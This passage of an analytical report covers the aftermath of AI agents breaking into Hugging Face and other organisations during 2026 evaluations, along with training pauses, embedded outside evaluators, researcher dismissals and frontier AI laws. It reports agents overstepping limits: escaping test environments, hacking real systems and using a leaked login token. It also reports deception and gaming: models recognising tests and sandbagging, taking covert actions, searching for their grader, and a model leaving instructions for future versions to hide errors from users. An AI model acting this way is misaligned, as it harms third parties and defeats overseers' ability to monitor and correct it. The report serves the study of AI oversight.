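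OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that some of their decisions about wording and redactions were affected by the worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to worry about this.

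A reader of the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash. METR's own proposal is also more ambitious. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would trace the behaviour back to the training that caused it, which could take weeks or months.

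### Using AI to investigate AI

Even with complete freedom, three people could not have read the evidence in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. If the average was only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

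The investigators gave most of this reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They spot-checked the agents' work where they could, but it ran to more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, so they may have made the attackers look more innocent or more impressive than they were. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

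The inquiry therefore partly supports both sides of the argument about whether voluntary work can keep up. AI made a useful investigation possible in days, as people who expect models to help with oversight would hope, but it also left three experts unable to check much of what they had learned. More time and staff would help, whether the investigators worked for a nonprofit or a government.

### Breaches at other testers and laboratories

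Safety tests had other victims in 2026 besides Hugging Face. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two further incidents, both at outside organisations that were testing its models.

On 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute began an evaluation in which agents had to break into a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access but did not explicitly tell them how they could use it. The Institute found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved one or more models from another laboratory. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that the other laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible.

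The second incident happened at Irregular, a cybersecurity company. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other laboratories' models in the same environment.

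Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations, some dating back to April. In October, Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* described a series of reports of AI misbehaviour from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The total number of incidents at OpenAI is unclear. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that some of them got into foreign government databases containing health information.

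OpenAI was responsible for some of these faults. Its staff let a test continue after an alarm, restarted testing two days after finding a serious break-in, and gave supposedly separate agents a service through which they could communicate. Other laboratories might have made better decisions.

But several organisations made the same underlying mistake of testing models for hacking ability in environments that the models could escape or that were never properly closed. One of them, the Institute, is a government body, so moving the tests out of the companies would not have solved the problem. The Institute noticed unusual data transfers within three days of starting its test and contained the activity about an hour later, whereas OpenAI took 12 days from restarting its tests to the alert that exposed the attack. But the Institute was slower to tell others, informing OpenAI on 3 August of activity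 it had discovered on 28 July.

### What the laboratories paused

Straight after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running on its research computers whenever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored this work gradually, under tighter controls. It also held back training or releases on four occasions:

| What OpenAI held back | Stated reason | How long |
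|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident, early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities and rapid progress in research | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To test the safeguards and the models' alignment on smaller runs first | Until 28 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A model got out of its test environment through a configuration error | 20 September to 1 October |
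| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not stay reliably within the limits of what users had authorised | No public end date by 18 November |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's research model learned some of its bad habits at this stage because several kinds of cheating earned rewards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns.

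The September pause ended after 11 days. OpenAI had already moved frontier training to an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web that agents could use without touching real sites. After a model found a way out, the company had teams of agents with strong hacking skills look for other weaknesses, and they found several, including previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that it strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training and internal use on 1 October. It now includes this kind of large-scale attack by its own models in the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can continue.

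The public learned of the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. Engadget noted that OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would be. It can therefore reverse this policy without breaking any promise that outsiders could identify.

Anthropic also paused some work. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These pauses were in addition to the delay to its next model's pretraining that Amodei described.

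In each case the company made the decision itself, and the public knows little about which people or bodies took part. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and that the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. This doesn't show whether the Committee ordered any of the pauses or was only told about them.

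A training pause is also hard for outsiders to verify. OpenAI gave no starting date for its two-week pause in August, and no independent body has publicly confirmed that the training stopped. Even if the company's account is true, it could leave out something important, such as how much other training continued. A cancelled release is easier to check because customers can see that the model isn't on sale, but they can't tell whether staff are using it.

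### Whether the process corrected itself

There is a reasonable case that OpenAI became more cautious after the incident. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, and the company resumed testing two days later. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access. This looks less serious, but OpenAI stopped frontier training for 11 days while it searched for other weaknesses. If the company had reacted this way in July, it might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

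OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. Its new monitoring system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The test on 27 June continued because nobody decided to stop it, whereas the new rule makes pausing the default after such an alert. This is probably the most useful change OpenAI made, if its staff follow the rule when they are busy. A separate review by METR and Redwood over the summer found flaws in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has patched them, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

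The new safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. It also says that the stronger security caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but hasn't published a figure. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pauses can't have been ruinous.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of its willingness to lose money. It could sell GPT-6 Astra by blocking some requests, but blocking requests does little if a model ignores limits its users set. Because OpenAI could still sell the earlier version, the delay cost it only the extra revenue the new model would have earned. But it withheld a planned product when there was no public sign that the new model had harmed anyone outside the company.

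The case against the process is that OpenAI made these changes only after Hugging Face had been attacked. It had seen agents break the rules in May, June and early July, and its response each time was too small. OpenAI told Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) that the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the attack. This is partly true, because it had also found evidence that Astra might be dangerous. But OpenAI lists the Hugging Face incident first among its reasons for the August pause, and the earlier warnings had led to nothing similar.

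On balance, the process did correct itself, though Hugging Face bore some of the harm that prompted the correction. The September pause shows that OpenAI had learned to act on a warning, but it came two months after a humiliating public failure, when any company would have been unusually careful. It is weak evidence of how OpenAI would react after two years without an incident, or how a laboratory that had never had one would react.

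The harm in July was also limited enough for people to repair. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and shut the agents out. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. That may be too pessimistic, since several smaller incidents have followed without a disaster. But a company can learn from its mistakes this way only if people can still repair the damage from the first serious one.

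## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

For several years, outside evaluators at AI laboratories mostly tested models before public release. Such a test would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. The agreements that followed are a clear improvement on the old arrangement but fall well short of that promise.

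### What a test before release can't show

OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In 2025, evaluators tested how well GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive people, get around oversight, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI lists the outside testers of an earlier model, o3, as the US and UK government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. OpenAI gave these testers copies of o3 saved during training as well as the final launch candidates.

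METR said it tested OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini in a hurry compared with earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest models*. METR thought more effort could have produced better scores, and added that testing before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

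Waiting a few weeks can fix a rushed test, but even a long test just before release comes after staff have started using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. During limited use inside OpenAI, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so they paused access and built new tests from what they learned. OpenAI handled this well, but staff found the failures by using the model, and the tests were supposed to make that use safe.

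One remedy is to spread the tests over a model's whole life. The UK AI Security Institute has suggested testing whenever a model in training passes the previous state of the art, and again after release if the developer connects it to a new tool.

More tests of a model would still not examine the company that built it. A central argument of GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) is that the harm a model can do in internal use depends on which systems it can reach, who watches it and who can switch it off. The Hugging Face incident illustrates this. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, dated 9 July, two days before the attack began. Apollo looked for deception, scheming and sabotage. Such an assessment could not have shown that OpenAI's on-call staff would trace an alarm to a hacking test and let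 the test continue.

Results for a single model may not carry over to a group of agents. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators can't assume a finding at one level of scope holds at another. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR "It's a mess" and said that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

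### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also harder to trust when a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. In March 2025 Apollo gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test, along with evidence that a high score would stop the model's release, to see whether it would do badly on purpose. In one version of the test, the model mentioned being evaluated in 33% of runs, according to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*. In one run it wrote several wrong answers, then reasoned that it was probably facing a test of ethics and should answer correctly.

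Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, puts the rate for the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at only 1–2%. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also reports 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. His figure for Sonnet is less than a tenth of eWeek's, so the rate evidently depends on the test as much as on the model, and these numbers do not show a growth trend. They also leave out every run in which a model recognises the test without writing that down. Hobbhahn describes models searching for the program that would grade them, a milder version of what OpenAI's agents did eight months later.

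The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo. The researchers wanted to reduce scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions before acting. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine alignment* reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from about 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised the tests, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself lowered the rate of scheming. According to Hobbhahn, covert behaviour became more common when the researchers removed this awareness and rarer when they added it.

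Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *r* of the situations it takes to be real, always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *a* of the tests. The tester then measures

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the tester measures a 5% rate of misbehaviour. If the next version recognises 95% of them, the tester measures 0.5% and reports a tenfold improvement, although the new version misbehaves just as often in real use.

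Awareness probably doesn't explain all of the o3 result. If the model's real behaviour hadn't changed, the rate could have fallen from 13% to 0.4% only if the trained model failed to recognise at most 0.4/13 of the tests, which means recognising at least about 97% of them. That is a high share, so the training probably did some good, but we can't tell how much from the two percentages.

By March 2026, Schoen (Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI) had reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that current models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access than they used to get.

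Some researchers think that tests for scheming were poor from the start. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the UK institute complained that many of them relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, took the report as proof that researchers had designed the tests to grab headlines. People who build the tests reply that extreme scenarios show what a model is capable of, even if it would rarely do it in practice. The criticism seems fair, but if the tests are this weak, a company that wants to release a model can't rely on reassuring results either.

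### Whether anyone can still read the reasoning

Most of these findings rely on what models write while they reason, and that evidence may be disappearing. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI until the autumn of 2026, wrote in October that he had warned for months that "we're losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think". His post appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes Korbak as one of the more outspoken people at the company about how hard GPT-6 Astra is to monitor.

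OpenAI agreed with part of this, writing on 9 October that keeping frontier models monitorable "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full. OpenAI gave no figure for how much of Astra's reasoning its staff can still follow, and referred readers to the model's system card and its research posts. By late November it had also released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, so it can help show whether written reasoning is drifting from ordinary language.

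If the reasoning becomes unreadable, outsiders will lose one of the few tools for telling whether a model is behaving well or only pretending to. They would then depend more on records that only the company has, such as what it rewarded during training. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only someone who can inspect the training data can tell whether the developer trained the model to pass that test.

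### From testing models to assessing companies

METR tried a different approach early in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, several AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the companies which confidential details it could disclose, and then published a public report.

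The report assesses companies, and METR plans to repeat the assessment at regular intervals, regardless of product launches. This removes the worst time pressure, but it also means that no launch depends on the findings. METR's information was at least seven weeks old at publication, a fairly long time when companies release new models every few months. The companies still decided which confidential information METR could publish.

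A small trial at OpenAI went further. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into the company to examine the system that monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, including ways agents might have avoided monitoring.

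Within three weeks, two people found weaknesses in the safeguard that OpenAI relies on to catch misbehaving agents, which they could hardly have done by questioning a model from outside. This is probably the best evidence so far that embedding evaluators works. The publication terms were much less impressive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it removed.

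### The promises of 12 September

Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would host independent evaluators with the access of an employee. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). His phrase, "employee-like access", is vague, but most people who have worked in an office roughly know what it means. An employee can read the internal chat, ask a colleague why a test was late, and follow up an odd remark without first agreeing on a research question.

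Evaluators quickly tried to turn the promise into terms. On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They asked for at least the following:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on what they find.
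2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise and encourages them to say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit.
4. The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
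5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including frank one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

Several signatories run or work for organisations that do such evaluations, so they have an interest in generous terms. But most of the list is hard to object to. An evaluator who sells the company something else, or who can't speak to staff alone, is less useful.

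GovAI recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover the monitoring of agents, the limits on what agents can access, and the alignment of the models. Apollo Research similarly argued in a 1 October piece that evaluators need deep and persistent access to check a company's claims about scheming. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that Apollo also wants all the relevant data, logs and documents, even when a developer would prefer to hide something unflattering.

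### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. OpenAI has already reported related behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, which during training began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

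Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the work into four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of that assessment.

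| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months, with no start date announced |
| Staff | A team on site | Six people |
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | Public and unreleased models, copies saved during training, relevant code, data and monitoring records, all limited to agreed models, periods and questions |
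| Contact with employees | Not among the published terms | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Approval of evaluators | OpenAI reviews and approves each person | Unclear |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request cuts of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request cuts of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
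| Results on internal models | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Apollo plans a public report that covers internal deployment |
| Disputes | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee; Transluce can also go to the Committee directly | OpenAI's general procedure for disputes with evaluators |

Apollo also had to accept a limit on what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. For example, if an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that OpenAI skipped a test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. A careful reader could learn something from the refusal, but much less than from the engineer's statement.

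Of OpenAI's four agreements with outside evaluators, METR's may allow the most freedom. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, subject to the access OpenAI has agreed to. A second METR assessment, of whether OpenAI's monitoring catches such behaviour, was still under discussion when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) described the agreements.

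Goodfire is harder to count as an evaluator. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them, so the work could be very useful to OpenAI without telling the public much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by the technology site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a point in favour of Goodfire's independence, but working for a client that recently considered buying it is still a reason for doubt.

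If they work full-time, six people will put in 24 person-months over four months, about 17 times the effort of the summer trial, in which two people spent three weeks. Apollo and Transluce can also tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in October.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce acknowledges in its announcement that its access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It can ask for more access as it goes along, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

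Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations really seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks talking to staff matters because they "help you find your blind spots". If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back.

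OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as "deep" and said it covers the tools and models most relevant to the safety claims under review.

The field has no settled standard, and the Frontier Model Forum calls the system of outside assessment "relatively nascent". But the AI Evaluator Forum had published its five conditions two months before OpenAI announced the contracts, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the same forum. The lack of a settled standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its own chief executive had promised, since the company didn't need one to know whether employees can use Slack.

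OpenAI has a better argument that it didn't emphasise, commercial secrecy. According to the Reuters report in CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable because organisations such as METR and Apollo work with several laboratories, so someone who reads all of OpenAI's internal messages in December could be at Anthropic in May.

The worry justifies tight rules about what evaluators can take away, but it is a weaker reason to limit what they see. In the summer trial, the devices never left the building, and GovAI counts stronger security among the advantages of having evaluators on site. Apollo Research has argued that an outsider could review sensitive details of a training run and report only the conclusion, which would make the company's claim more credible without revealing its secrets. Readers, who now have to trust the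 company, would have to trust the evaluator.

Of the Forum's conditions, OpenAI does best on variety, because it chose four organisations with different skills. It also does well on independence, since Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control. The redaction terms are worse. The Forum would allow cuts only for a short list of reasons, while OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", which covers nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a laboratory. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious restriction, because the case for embedding evaluators began with the risks of models that the public can't use.

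The protection against retaliation is only partial. Transluce doesn't depend on OpenAI's money, so it can't lose a fee by writing a harsh report. But it hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, and OpenAI has agreed to that only as an intention. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism in the first report.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the post didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. He is glad the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and hopes they will lead to the access Altman described. His view seems about right, because a company that had never let outsiders study its largest training run might sensibly begin with a limited trial. Korbak will have been right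 if the 2027 agreements look like these ones.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic made its pledge first and has chosen a very different kind of partner. Its first embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and should be able to observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

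On paper, this is closer to the September promise than anything OpenAI has signed. But Anthropic admits that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and far less is known about its terms than about Transluce's. It is unclear how long the evaluators will stay, how many there will be, or what Anthropic can remove from their reports. Apollo's agreement gives evaluators less access than Anthropic has promised, but readers can learn a good deal about the limits from it.

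The main objection is that Accenture has other business with Anthropic. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group. The Forum's first condition excludes evaluators that have other significant business with the company they assess, and Accenture seems clearly to fail it. If Faculty found something alarming, Accenture would have to weigh a harsh report against its relationship with a valuable partner. Even if Faculty's researchers are honest, their managers may prefer softer wording.

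Anthropic will also pay for the work. That alone doesn't break the Forum's conditions, because the signatories object only to payment that depends on the findings. Companies routinely pay the accountants who audit them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A large firm can supply more staff than a small nonprofit and probably depends less on any one client. Even so, a firm that earns money from a laboratory in two ways is an odd choice for the first independent evaluator.

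Anthropic could answer the objection by adding evaluators without such ties. It was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, and METR was already investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. A nonprofit with its own funding and Faculty's level of access would come much closer to meeting the Forum's conditions than either company's current arrangement does.

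### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood inquiry. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor models, and to let its own safety staff talk openly with outsiders.

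Each gives a different account of the reasons. Korbak says the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

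OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once. It says its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes and beyond any work with an outside evaluator. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

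Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI has a good reason to give few details, since employers normally keep such cases private, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. But all three say the explanations they received don't add up, and two say those explanations concerned their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI had just promised to open itself to outsiders, so it should have expected people to ask for more than a general statement.

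The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. That hasn't happened, and METR received one of the November agreements, perhaps the most open-ended one. The effect on other staff could last longer. Engineers at OpenAI now know that the company dismissed Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR, and that, by his account, it gave his contact with METR as the reason. Even if the company's account is entirely true, an engineer may well decide to tell evaluators no more than the approved minimum.

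The Forum's five conditions would not have helped much here, because they protect evaluators from retaliation but not employees who tell evaluators something inconvenient. An evaluator with access to every document may still not know which one to read first, and the employees who could point it out could lose their jobs for doing so.

### The first findings, and who will read them

The only published findings from embedded work at OpenAI come from the summer trial of its monitoring system. Transluce's six weeks of work will run from early December to the middle of January 2027, and its report will come later. Apollo plans two reports, the first on whether training rewards models for undermining control.

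The published terms don't give evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release. But the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, including any about internal models. This will give the Committee a report that OpenAI's management didn't write. In 2027, Transluce hopes to study how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether a model is ready for the public, a process outside testers have rarely been able to see.

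## Laws that make safety duties and outside checks compulsory

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview, and Anthropic picked a business partner as its first embedded evaluator. A law can take such decisions away from a company. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable models, but these laws leave more of the decisions to the companies than one might expect.

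The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements do not start until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

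| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ training operations, on the EU market | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Companies with the most duties | Any provider of such a model | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| What the public gets | A summary of the training data | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
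| Who checks | The Commission and, under the Code of Practice, outside evaluators | The Attorney General | A new state office and the Attorney General | A yearly auditor, a state agency and the Attorney General |
| Independence of outside checkers | Required by the Code | No outside check required | No outside check required | No financial interest in either direction, no fee tied to the result |
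| Who can stop a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can stop a training run | Nobody, expressly | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

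### What the European rules add

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the EU has no revenue test. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The provider must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties don't depend on what the company has promised in its own policy, which is the biggest difference from the American laws.

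A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories promise to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model. The Code allows two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or safer. It can also do so if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. METR, Apollo and others already test models for several laboratories, so a large company would struggle to argue that nobody suitable exists. The first exception looks easier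 to abuse, because the company itself judges how the two models' safety compares.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the provider withdraw it. No American state has given its officials a comparable power over frontier models. But the Commission's powers were only four months old at the start of December 2026, and the withdrawal power applies to models already on the market.

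The EU's fines are also much larger. A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in Europe and at most $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois. A company won't delay a flagship model to avoid a $1 million fine if it expects the delay to cost hundreds of millions.

### What the American laws require

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publish a safety framework, publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois require much the same.

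The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both require a company's framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and must then follow the framework it wrote. Its report on a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, so a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

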